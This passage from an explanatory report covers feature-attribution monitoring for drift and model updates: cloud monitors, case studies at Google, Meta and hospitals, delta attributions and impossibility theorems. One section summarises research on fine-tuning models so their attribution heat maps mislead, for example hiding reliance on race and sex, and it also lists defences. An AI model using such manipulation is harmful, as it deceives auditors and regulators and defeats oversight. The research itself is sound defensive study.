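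Suppose the lender rejects applicants whose risk score 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 4. A new applicant has a credit shortfall of 1.2 and an income shortfall of 3. The closest match is an old applicant at (1, 1) who repaid. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

| Features at their new values | Input | Score | Decision | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1) | 3 | Approve | 0 |
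| Credit | (1.2, 1) | 3.4 | Approve | 0 |
| Income | (1, 3) | 5 | Reject | 1 |
| Both | (1.2, 3) | 5.4 | Reject | 1 |

The change in credit makes no difference whether or not income has changed, so credit's contribution is 0 and income's is the whole loss of 1.

This is the right answer if the new applicant would repay. That is plausible if a faulty form recorded monthly income as annual income, because the error would change the data but not the borrower. If the applicant does earn less, the borrowed outcome may be wrong and the model may have been right to reject them. Decker and colleagues prove that if the loss is at most 1 and the outcome probabilities of matched cases differ by at most ε, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one. With ε = 0.05 and an estimated error rate of 15%, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

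They tested the method on image classifiers by simulating problems such as fog and specks on a camera lens. They restored some pixels to their original values and checked whether the recovery in performance correlated with those pixels' scores. On handwritten digits, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.82 for the eight kinds of damage. A simpler method, which takes the difference between an image's ordinary SHAP values and those of its match, had correlations between 0.01 and 0.32. On images of clothing, the simpler method never exceeded 0.06. A large change in a feature's attribution is therefore poor evidence that the feature is causing errors, at least for individual images.

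The results for tabular data were much weaker. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the column's scores with the true changes in loss. Across four datasets and two types of model, their method's correlation was 0.43 in one case and no higher than 0.12 in the other seven. With correlations this low, a lender could not rely on the scores to decide which data problem to fix first.

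### Explaining a change in average predictions

A bank may also want to know why its approval rate has changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the proportions of subgroups, such as the share of applicants with jobs or the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000.

The subgroups come from a decision tree. Imagine a tree that approves 10% of applicants without jobs, 40% of employed applicants on low incomes and 80% of other employed applicants. Between two years, the employed share falls from 80% to 70%, and the low-income share of employed applicants falls from 50% to 30%. The method calculates the approval rate with each combination of old and new shares:

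| Employed share | Low-income share of employed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% | Old, 50% | 50.0% |
| New, 70% | Old, 50% | 45.0% |
| Old, 80% | New, 30% | 56.4% |
| New, 70% | New, 30% | 50.6% |

Averaged over both orders, the effects on the approval rate were a decrease of 5.4 points from the fall in employment and an increase of 6.0 from the change in incomes, which add up to the observed increase of 0.6 points. As in the swapped-range example, two large effects nearly cancel, so the prediction barely changes. Here the bank also learns how the population changed, which would be unclear from a list of shifted features.

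For a single tree, the explanation is always complete. For a forest or boosted ensemble, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree and keep the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, they train a small tree to analyse. In tests on 250 shifts between states and years in US census data, using trees with eight leaves, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% of the change for every type of model.

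Even when the unexplained part is small, another tree in the same forest may split applicants into different subgroups and explain the change almost as well, so the bank should check whether several good trees agree before it acts on one. The unexplained part can also be small because errors in different subgroups cancel out. The method uses only inputs and predictions, so it can account for a higher approval rate but can't show whether the additional loans are good ones.

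## What have attribution monitors caught in deployed systems?

An attribution monitor compares a deployed model's current attributions with those from training or from an earlier period, and alerts an engineer if they differ too much. Amazon and Google have offered such monitors to cloud customers. Much of the evidence on how well the monitors work comes from companies describing their own tools.

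### Amazon's ranking score

SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares the order of the features in training data and live data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula for its score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

nDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] ÷ [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ].

Here a(f) is the attribution of feature f in the training data, aggregated over many inputs. The feature in position i is fᵢ in the training ranking and f′ᵢ in the live ranking. The logarithm gives lower positions less weight. The score is 1 if the two rankings match, and Clarify raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

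The documentation gives the example of a college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score (an entrance test), 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 respectively, so the order has reversed.

| Position | Divide by | Training order | Term | Live order | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | SAT score, 0.70 | 0.700 | Class rank, 0.05 | 0.050 |
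| 2 | 1.585 | Grades, 0.50 | 0.315 | Grades, 0.50 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 2 | Class rank, 0.05 | 0.025 | SAT score, 0.70 | 0.350 |
| Sum | | | 1.040 | | 0.715 |

The score is 0.715/1.040, or 0.69, which triggers an alert.

The live attributions affect the score only through their order. Live values of 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 would also give 0.69, although the three features would then matter almost equally. If every attribution fell to a tenth of its training value, the score would stay at 1.

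A less drastic change of order may not trigger an alert. If grades overtook the SAT score and class rank stayed last, the formula would give 0.93, even though the model's most important feature had changed. Swaps between features that had nearly equal attributions in training barely lower the result, which should prevent some false alarms. For example, reversing the order of features with training attributions of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 gives 0.99, whereas Spearman's rank correlation would be −1.

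SageMaker Model Monitor runs such checks on live models. It analyses data in hourly batches, which is frequent enough to give a useful signal, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021). But when an hour has few predictions, the average is noisy and the ranking can change by chance. An operator can estimate this noise by computing the score for random batches of the same size from a period with no known problems.

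### When an effect reverses

Nigenda and colleagues define attribution drift as an influential feature losing its influence, or an uninfluential one gaining it. This definition excludes a feature that stays equally influential but starts to push predictions in the opposite direction. A monitor that averages absolute SHAP values cannot detect that reversal.

Suppose a lender uses the earlier risk score 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the credit shortfall and x₂ the income shortfall, and rejects anyone who scores above 0. Applicant A has shortfalls of (1, 1) and applicant B has (−1, −1). The reference means are zero. A credit bureau then changes its data format, and the lender's system starts reading credit shortfalls with the wrong sign.

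| | Attributions before | Decision before | Attributions after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | (2, 1) | Reject | (−2, 1) | Approve |
| Applicant B | (−2, −1) | Approve | (2, −1) | Reject |
| Mean absolute value | (2, 1) | | (2, 1) | |

Both decisions are now wrong, but the mean absolute values are unchanged and nDCG is 1. Retraining could produce the same attributions by changing the weight on credit from 2 to −2.

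The two attributions now have opposite signs for each applicant. Averaging the signed values would not reveal this change, because both averages are zero before and after. The classifier-based detector described earlier could find it, but only if its classifier can combine features, as a decision tree can.

### Google's monitor

Google's attribution monitor is part of Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* defines skew as a difference between a feature's attributions in production and in the training data, and drift as a significant change in the feature's production attributions over time.

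The two comparisons can give different results. If a feature's average attribution falls by 5% a week, each week looks much like the last, but after 20 weeks the feature has lost 64% of its attribution. A comparison with training data would show the decline. As with the classifier-based detector, though, the baseline should come from records held out of training.

Taly and Sato (2021) explain in *Monitoring feature attributions* that the monitor compares each feature's average absolute attribution. Unlike nDCG, this average can change even if the features' ranking stays the same. It is in the same units as the prediction, so the right threshold depends on the model. A change of 0.3 would be large for a predicted probability but negligible for a duration in minutes.

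### Availability in 2026

Both companies are phasing out parts of these services. AWS is closing Model Monitor to new customers (*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*) and is doing the same with Clarify from July 30, 2026 (*Clarify availability change*). Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS plans no new features.

AWS recommends replacing Model Monitor with a set of open-source tools, which it says can also detect attribution drift. The seven ready-made solutions it lists focus mainly on data drift, model quality, language-model outputs and computing resources, not on attributions. To monitor attributions, AWS advises customers to run the SHAP library on a schedule, which leaves them to choose a score and a threshold.

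Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* still lists attribution monitoring. It describes an older version that is generally available and a newer one, in preview, that tracks SHAP values. But the attribution monitor relies on Vertex Explainable AI, which Google Cloud deprecated on March 16, 2026 and will shut down a year later. Customers who want attribution alerts after that will probably need another way to compute attributions, and Google suggests the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries.

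### A failing feature at Google

Taly and Sato describe a fault that Google found through attribution monitoring in October 2019, in a service that recommends content to billions of users. An engineer received an alert that one feature, referred to as F1, had suddenly lost importance. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply.

After the engineer retrained the model, the features F4 and F6 became more important and made up for the loss of F1, and the model's quality recovered. Further investigation showed that another team produced F1 and that an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many inputs.

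The investigation found a specific cause outside the model, which is good evidence that the monitor pointed to a real fault. The case is weaker evidence that Google needed attributions to find the fault. A simple count of missing values should also have shown the problem, and Taly and Sato do not say whether Google had such a check on F1. A monitor that tracked accuracy could also have raised an alarm, although it would not have identified the feature.

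The repair also changed the attributions, increasing the importance of F4 and F6. A monitor that still used the old version as its baseline could have flagged the repaired model, so the baseline needs updating after each retraining.

The account gives no false-alarm rate, but it describes how the method can fail. In one example, the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and the model outputs the first feature. If the second feature is always 0 in training and always 1 in production, the model goes from always right to always wrong. Yet the second feature's attribution is zero throughout, and the first feature's attributions do not change as long as its values are 0 and 1 equally often in both periods.

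The same example can also produce false alarms. If production contains only inputs of (1, 0), the first feature's distribution has changed considerably, but the model is always right. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring the input distributions as well as the attributions. In the first case, an input monitor would detect the change that makes every prediction wrong.

### Tracing anomalies at Meta

Meta's advertising models learn continuously from what users click, so a corrupted feature can affect the data that later versions learn from. If this makes the model overestimate interest in an advert, Meta shows the advert more often. Users click on it less than predicted, and these results enter the training data. By the time engineers investigate, the inputs, the outcomes and the model may all have changed.

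*Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta looks for the original fault behind a prediction anomaly. A separate measure, calibration, first flags the problem. It is the number of events the model predicted divided by the number that occurred, so it should be close to 1. Attributions then help engineers decide which of the model's features to investigate.

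The system takes a sample of inputs from the anomaly and another from before it. It replaces each feature with a fixed default value and records how much the prediction changes on a logarithmic scale. These scores form a simple kind of attribution, without additivity. The importance of feature j is

Iⱼ = cⱼ × median of the non-zero |wᵢⱼ|,

where wᵢⱼ is the score of feature j for input i and cⱼ is the share of inputs with a non-zero score. If a feature has a non-zero score for 90% of inputs and a median of 0.2, its importance is 0.18. If half of those values go missing at random, its importance falls to about 0.09. Engineers receive a list of the 30 features whose importance changed most, then check where each feature comes from and what else happened at the time.

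The system uses the same saved version of the model for both samples, so retraining cannot affect the comparison. It takes the earlier sample from the same hour on the previous day, because some features follow a daily cycle.

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated faults and one modelled on a real incident. For comparison, they ranked features by how much their correlation with the prediction changed, which takes much less computation. The table groups the faults by type and shows how many corrupted features were in each method's top 30.

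| Type of fault | Cases | Corrupted features | Found by attributions | Found by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Features replaced with defaults | 4 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Lists of IDs with entries removed or weights set to zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted embeddings | 1 | 2 | 2 | Not tested |

Overall, attributions found 68% of the corrupted features and correlation found 35%. On the ten cases that both methods covered, attributions found 65%. Attributions found at least one corrupted feature in every case, while correlation did so in half.

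The advantage was smallest for features replaced with defaults, the kind of fault closest to Google's. Attributions detected only half of these features, and in one case they detected one of three while correlation detected all three. Most of the missed features had little importance before the fault. Losing such a feature usually does little harm by itself, but it can still help identify which data source has failed.

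The case based on a real incident involved two embeddings, lists of numbers that another model produces to summarise data. An error in how Meta's systems encoded them made the resulting vectors about 30,000 times as long and lowered the average prediction by 8.8%. Both features had mattered little, but their importance rose from 0.003 to 0.63 and from 0.008 to 1.18, putting them first and second on the list. Engineers then made the model less sensitive to this error by adding a step that rescales such vectors.

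In the simulations, the researchers inserted the faults themselves, so the results are easy to check, but the faults may be simpler than those that occur in practice. The three faults in lists of IDs changed the average prediction by less than 0.25%, so monitoring calibration might never have led anyone to look for them. Because the method averages absolute scores, it could miss a reversal of sign. Vishnampet and colleagues acknowledge this but say such reversals are uncommon in practice.

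Meta also tried using attributions to raise alarms continuously, but many of the alerts did not correspond to a corrupted feature. Vishnampet and colleagues, who give no figure for the false-alarm rate, say the monitor could not easily distinguish corruption from ordinary changes in outcomes or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They still found the continuously updated scores useful for speeding up an investigation once another measure had flagged a problem.

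### Attributing the loss in a hospital model

When outcomes are available, a monitor can attribute the model's loss instead of its prediction. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) do this by replacing the expected output v(S) in the Shapley formula with the expected loss. The attributions for each case then sum to its loss minus the average loss. A feature with a negative value made the prediction more accurate, and one with a positive value made it less accurate.

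Suppose a model predicts that an operation will last 100 minutes in room 6 and 60 minutes in any other room. The reference data come from the other rooms, and the loss is the squared error. For a 100-minute operation in room 6, knowing the room reduces the loss from 1,600 to 0, so the room's loss attribution is −1,600. Then a software error records a 60-minute operation from another room as taking place in room 6. The recorded room now raises the loss from 0 to 1,600, so its loss attribution is +1,600. The ordinary attribution is +40 minutes in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the error.

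The same calculation can reveal concept drift, which leaves a fixed model's ordinary attributions unchanged. If operations in room 6 really became shorter, the room's loss attribution would rise in the same way. The monitor therefore shows which feature is causing errors, but not whether the data are wrong or the world has changed.

Lundberg and colleagues tested the idea on 147,000 hospital procedures with 2,185 features. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long each procedure would take, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospitals had deployed it. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall loss did not visibly change, because few procedures took place in those rooms, but the loss attribution for room 6 changed clearly from negative to positive.

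The researchers also found two problems they had not created. The loss attribution for general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short time early in the simulated deployment. They checked the hospital's records and found that a broken software link had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures.

The other problem developed gradually and involved ablation, a treatment for an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. The feature that marked these procedures improved the predictions at first but eventually made them worse. According to records from the laboratory that performed the ablations, the procedure had become much faster. The hospital had adopted a new type of catheter, other catheters had improved, and specialised staff had shortened the preparation time.

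The rise in this feature's loss attribution had a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The researchers tested it after noticing it among 2,185 features, but multiplying the p-value by 2,185 to correct for that selection still gives about 10⁻¹⁵. A routine alarm on that many features would need a strict threshold, because a 1% weekly chance of a false alarm per feature would give the hospital about 22 false alarms a week. Lundberg and colleagues did not set an alarm rule or report how many other features changed without an identifiable cause, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

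This method is practical for scheduling because a hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends. A lender learns much later whether a loan is repaid, so it could make many more bad decisions before loss attributions revealed a fault.

### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied the sudden change brought by the pandemic, using attributions computed without outcomes. They trained a model on emergency visits to Southampton General Hospital in England to predict whether a patient would be admitted. They then applied it to 37,367 later pre-pandemic visits and 4,726 visits during the pandemic.

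Each feature's importance was measured as its share of the total absolute SHAP value for each visit, averaged by week. During the pandemic, respiration rate, mode of arrival and the detailed triage category became more important, while the patient's general complaint and number of existing conditions became less important.

The researchers found possible reasons for these changes in hospital records. Staff recorded vital signs such as respiration rate for a larger share of patients. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, so ambulance arrivals made up a larger share. The system at first had no category for COVID-19, and staff more often entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". These explanations fit the data, but the researchers did not test them separately, for example by restoring the old rate of missing vital signs and recalculating the attributions.

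Using shares also makes the cause harder to identify. If two features each have an absolute attribution of 2 and the second falls to 1, the first feature's share rises from 50% to 67% even though its own attribution has not changed. Some of the apparent rise in the importance of respiration rate could therefore reflect the loss of useful information from the complaint field. Plotting the unscaled attributions as well would help distinguish this effect from an increase in respiration rate's own attribution.

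The model's AUC fell only from 0.856 to 0.826. In the first weeks of March 2020, its weekly AUC had not fallen significantly, although patients' behaviour and hospital procedures had already changed. Duckworth and colleagues argue that attributions could indicate a need to retrain before performance drops. But the importance of respiration rate had also peaked in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, while the model's performance remained stable. An alarm then might have helped detect an outbreak, but it would have been a false alarm for a team checking whether the model was failing.

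Weekly counts of walk-ins and recorded vital signs also showed the disruption clearly. The attributions added information about which changes affected the model's predictions. Duckworth and colleagues did not test whether this information would have led to better retraining decisions than the counts alone, and they acknowledge that their method cannot formally detect concept drift. Research on drift in this kind of model remains limited, according to *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*.

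## Can a change in attributions reveal a change in behaviour?

When a lender updates a model, it can run both versions on the same applicants and subtract the old attributions from the new ones. For input gradients and SHAP, this difference, called the delta attribution, has an exact mathematical meaning, which also shows what it can miss.

### The attribution of the difference

Let f_A be the old version of the model, f_B the new one, and D(x) = f_B(x) − f_A(x) the change in the score of applicant x. Because differentiation is linear, the gradient of D is the gradient of f_B minus the gradient of f_A.

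SHAP takes two steps. It starts from v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known, which has an interventional and a conditional variant. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* defines both variants as expectations of the model's output. The difference between two expectations over the same data is the expectation of the difference, so

v_B(S) − v_A(S) = v_D(S).

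The Shapley formula then multiplies changes in v by fixed weights and adds them up. Subtracting the old version's sum from the new one's gives

φᵢ(B) − φᵢ(A) = Σ weight(S) × [ v_D(S ∪ {i}) − v_D(S) ] = φᵢ(D).

The delta attribution is therefore the SHAP value of the difference between the two models. In the earlier example, fine-tuning changed the weights from (2, 1) to (3, 1), so D(x) = x₁. For the applicant at (1, 3), the SHAP values of D are (1, 0), which equals (3, 3) − (2, 3).

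Both versions must use the same reference data and output scale. The result also fails if the lender takes absolute values before subtracting, because that hides changes of sign.

A lender can also explain D directly, with one run of the explainer. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* does this with two neural networks trained on data about gambles. The SHAP values show how much, and in which direction, each feature of a gamble contributed to the difference between the networks' predictions. If the explainer samples at random, using a single run also avoids combining the sampling noise from two runs.

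### A change that no attribution shows

By additivity, the delta attributions for an applicant sum to D(x) minus the average of D over the reference data. This sum is how much more the applicant's score changed than the average score did.

This explains the earlier case of an update that adds a constant to every risk score. If the constant is 0.3, then D is 0.3 everywhere. Its gradient is zero and v_D(S) is 0.3 for every set S, so every delta attribution is zero. But if the lender rejects applicants with scores above 0, everyone whose old score was between −0.3 and 0 was approved before the update and is rejected after it. With weights of (2, 1) and independent, normally distributed features, that is about 5.3% of all applicants.

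A constant shift in the model's output is the only change that leaves SHAP attributions the same for every possible input, because if the delta attributions are all zero, D must equal its average everywhere. A lender can detect such a shift by recording each version's average output on the reference data alongside the attributions. It must also record the threshold, because lowering the threshold to −0.3 would reject the same people without changing the model.

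The output scale matters too. Suppose the scores are log-odds but the lender explains probabilities. Adding 0.3 to a score then raises a 12% probability by 3.5 percentage points and a 50% probability by 7.4. Because the shift is no longer constant, the attributions can change.

### Delta-Audit

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) tested whether delta attributions follow changes in a model's output. It used three small datasets of breast tumour measurements (569 records, 30 features), chemical analyses of wine (178 records, 13 features) and images of handwritten digits (1,797 images, 64 pixels each). On each dataset, it compared three pairs of models from each of five classical families, for a total of 45 comparisons. The two models in each pair differed in settings such as tree depth.

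Their explainer replaces one feature at a time with its typical training value and records how far the score falls. They compared the resulting delta attributions with the change in score in two ways:

- Behaviour–attribution coupling is the correlation, across test inputs, between the total absolute delta attribution and the absolute change in score.
- Delta conservation error, or additive error, is the average gap between the sum of an input's delta attributions and its change in score.

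For the update from (2, 1) to (3, 1), with typical values of zero, the total delta attribution and the change in score both have size |x₁|, so the coupling is 1 and the additive error is 0. For the update that adds 0.3 to every score, the coupling is undefined because the delta attributions do not vary. The additive error is 0.3, so it would detect the constant shift.

The table gives the averages for each family.

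| Model family | Total delta attribution | Additive error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machines | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Hemmat and Fatemi conclude that their measures distinguish cosmetic updates from meaningful ones. In five settings, the top ten features were identical and the additive error was exactly zero.

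But in all five, the two models should be the same function. Three of the pairs changed only the algorithm that searches for nearest neighbours, and both algorithms find the same neighbours. A fourth changed how a support vector machine sets its kernel width, but both rules give the same width on standardised data. The fifth changed how many features a random forest considers at each split, from the square root of 13 to its base-2 logarithm, and both round down to 3. These results confirm that the code works, but they don't show that a small change in the function leaves the top features unchanged.

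On the wine data, the same change of kernel-width rule had a coupling of 0.956. Hemmat and Fatemi list it among the large structural changes, although the two rules should differ on this data only by rounding error. Coupling is a correlation, which ignores the size of the changes, so it can be high even when both the attributions and the scores have barely changed.

### How much of the coupling is built in

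The explainer computes attributions from the same scores that define the change in behaviour. Feature j's attribution is the applicant's score minus the score of an altered copy with feature j replaced, so its delta attribution is

D(x) − D(x with feature j replaced).

The first term, the change in the applicant's score, appears in every feature's delta attribution. Suppose a new version changes each real applicant's score by a different amount but leaves the scores of all the altered copies unchanged. An applicant whose score rises by 1 then has a delta attribution of 1 for each feature. With 30 features, the total is 30 and the additive error is 29. The coupling across applicants is perfect, but the lender cannot tell from the attributions which feature matters, because each applicant's attributions are all equal.

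The results for random forests somewhat resemble the invented case, where the additive error is 97% of the total delta attribution. It is 82% for random forests and 93% for k-nearest neighbours. The log-odds scale that the audit uses for these models may be part of the reason. When a model gives a class a probability of 1, a small constant keeps the log-odds finite, and the score is about 20.7. At a probability of 0.99, it is 4.6. A single tree voting differently in a forest of 100 can therefore move the score by 16. On the tumour data, going from 100 trees to 300 was enough to produce a total delta attribution of 38.79.

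The additive error also combines the change in the model's output at the typical input with the effect of interactions between features. A model without interactions, such as logistic regression, has only the first part, so the 0.53 in the table is a shift of the kind that attributions miss. For forests, interactions add to the error, and a shift of 0.3 would be easy to overlook against an average error of 29.61. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest switching to Integrated Gradients when the error is high, because that method is additive. But its delta attributions leave out the change at the reference point, so the error would be zero only if both versions of the model gave the reference the same score.

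A more demanding test would use attributions from one set of cases to predict changes in behaviour on another. For example, a lender could compute delta attributions for half of its applicants, use them to predict which groups in the other half will get different decisions, and then compare the predictions with the actual decisions.

The audit used a single random seed, so it cannot separate the effect of a setting from retraining noise. The wine test set has only about 36 records. Hemmat and Fatemi tested no deep networks or fine-tuned models, so their results are weak evidence about the updates that developers of language or image models make.

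### When attributions change and decisions do not

Suppose a loan application records income twice, as an annual and a monthly figure, and the two agree for every real applicant. After standardisation they are the same number. The old version of the model gives the annual figure a weight of 2 and the monthly figure a weight of 0, and the new version swaps these weights. Every applicant keeps the same score, but the gradients change from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The SHAP values for an applicant at (1, 1) change in the same way if the explainer fills in unknown features with values drawn from the whole reference dataset.

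The derivation above explains why. The versions' outputs differ by twice the monthly figure minus twice the annual one. This difference is zero for real applicants but not for the artificial inputs the explainer creates by mixing records. If the explainer instead fills in unknown features with values consistent with the known ones, it never creates such inputs, so both versions receive SHAP values of (1, 1) and the delta attribution is zero.

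Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version of this. They assume that real data lie on a surface whose dimension, d, is far smaller than the number of input features, D. Training determines how the model's output changes along the surface but not how it changes in directions that leave the surface. So for any classifier, another exists that gives the same output for all real data but has gradients close to any chosen pattern. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the gradients and the pattern is at most d/D.

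This bound is small for images, which have many pixels and much redundancy. If 20 tabular features vary in only ten dimensions, the bound is 0.5 out of a largest possible gap of 1, so the theorem guarantees little. With redundant columns, such as the two income figures, individual attributions can still change.

Using three image datasets, Anders and colleagues trained networks to imitate an existing classifier but produce explanations the researchers had chosen. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the explanations' similarity to the chosen pattern was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

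Heo, Joo and Moon had already shown in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) that fine-tuning can do this to large image classifiers. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded misleading heat maps, much as Park and colleagues later added one to preserve the original maps. In one set of tests, they tried three forms of manipulation on three networks, targeting two explainers. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the manipulation met their criterion for success on more than half of 10,000 test images. Across all their manipulated networks, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

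Networks with similar accuracy can work differently, so Heo and colleagues tested one of the manipulated networks further. They altered pixels in the order of importance given by a heat map and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. The order from the original network's heat maps worked almost equally well for both networks, but the order from the manipulated network's heat maps did worse than a random one. The manipulated network apparently still relied on much the same parts of the image, but its heat maps no longer showed them.

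Someone could manipulate attributions to pass off a biased model as a fair one. In an income-prediction example, Heo and colleagues made race and sex appear unimportant in a model's attributions with almost no change in its accuracy. A regulator with only the new version and its attributions could not tell this from a real correction. If the regulator could run both versions, they could change the sex recorded for each applicant and see whether the scores still changed.

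Some explainers are harder to mislead. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of the network's top-five accuracy to get a convincing false result from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface on which the data lie. In the income example, this turns both (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (1, 1). The surface is easy to find there, but estimating it for a standard collection of small colour photographs took 48 hours on four graphics processors.

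Drift of this kind can still matter. If a faulty form later replaces every monthly income with the average, the old version in the example still gives the applicant at (1, 1) a score of 2, while the new one gives 0. The delta attribution was a false alarm about current decisions, but it correctly showed that the new version depends on a different column.

Even a real change in what a model uses is easy to misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose one feature is an applicant's financial strength plus a measurement error, and a second records the error alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first. If an updated model starts doing this, the second feature gains attribution even though it is still unrelated to repayment. Gradients, SHAP,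 LIME and Integrated Gradients all give weight to such variables.

### When behaviour changes and attributions do not

Some explainers hardly respond to changes in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's. A developer who monitored updates with either of these two methods could replace a working network with an untrained one and see almost no change in the explanations.

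In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction, which looks reasonable to a person. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a model.

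Later work qualifies these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the test depends on the images. When a picture contains one object, a map that highlights it may look right for any network. The paper's experiments used pictures built to contain several objects, and networks trained to classify one of them. On these pictures, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave maps that differed clearly from those of a random network. This weakens the general case against Guided Backpropagation, but not the finding that its maps can stay the same on ordinary photographs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the network's weights were randomised.

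Researchers still use the test to vet new explainers, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But passing it is weak evidence that an explainer is suitable for monitoring updates. Random weights destroy everything the network has learned, and an explainer that responds to such a large change may still miss the effects of an ordinary fine-tuning run. Passing also doesn't protect an explainer against manipulation, since Heo and colleagues misled Grad-CAM, which passes. A more relevant test would make small updates with known effects, such as teaching a model to ignore one feature, and check whether the attributions change accordingly.

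A sound explainer can also miss a change that affects none of the inputs it explains. Suppose an update changes the scores of one applicant in 1,000, and the lender compares explanations for 1,000 applicants chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of the affected applicants. Lowering that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 3,000.

An applicant's gradients stay exactly the same if the update doesn't change the model near that applicant. SHAP values can still shift slightly, because they are measured against the average score over the reference data. If the affected scores rise by 2, the average score rises by 0.002, and each unaffected applicant's delta attributions sum to −0.002. Sampling noise would easily hide a change that small. Averaging attributions across applicants hides the update's effect even when the sample includes an affected applicant, so the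 lender should also look at the largest individual changes.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what a single attribution reveals about a model's behaviour near an input. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete (additive in the sense used here) and linear. They call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that researchers often treat these properties as desirable.

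A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let x be an applicant's income shortfall, with a reference value of 0. The SHAP value at x = 1 is then the score at 1 minus the score at 0. The table gives three versions of a risk model, each linear between the points shown. Beyond 0.8, each line continues in the same direction.

| Version | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | SHAP value at 1 | Effect of cutting the shortfall to 0.8 |
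|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| C | −2 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |

If the lender replaces A with B, the applicant's delta attribution is zero, although a slightly higher income now raises the risk score instead of lowering it. If the lender replaces A with C, the delta attribution is 2, although C behaves the same as A near the applicant. SHAP compares the applicant with a distant reference, so the attribution depends on the model's behaviour near the reference as well as near the applicant.

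Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models always exist under two assumptions. The feature must take continuous values, with some of the reference data outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also include models that combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately large neural networks can do. Then, for any choice of attribution and local behaviour, there is a model that has both.

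It follows that no rule based on the attribution can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Take a rule that should raise an alarm when the score falls as income rises, and not when it increases. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models of the first type, that it raises the alarm. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models of the second type, that it stays silent. The theorem states that

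specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. A delta attribution is the attribution of D, so the theorem also applies to updates if the possible differences between versions form an equally rich class.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. A feature can have an effect even if its interventional SHAP value is zero, although a feature with no effect does get a value of zero.

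### How far the theorems reach

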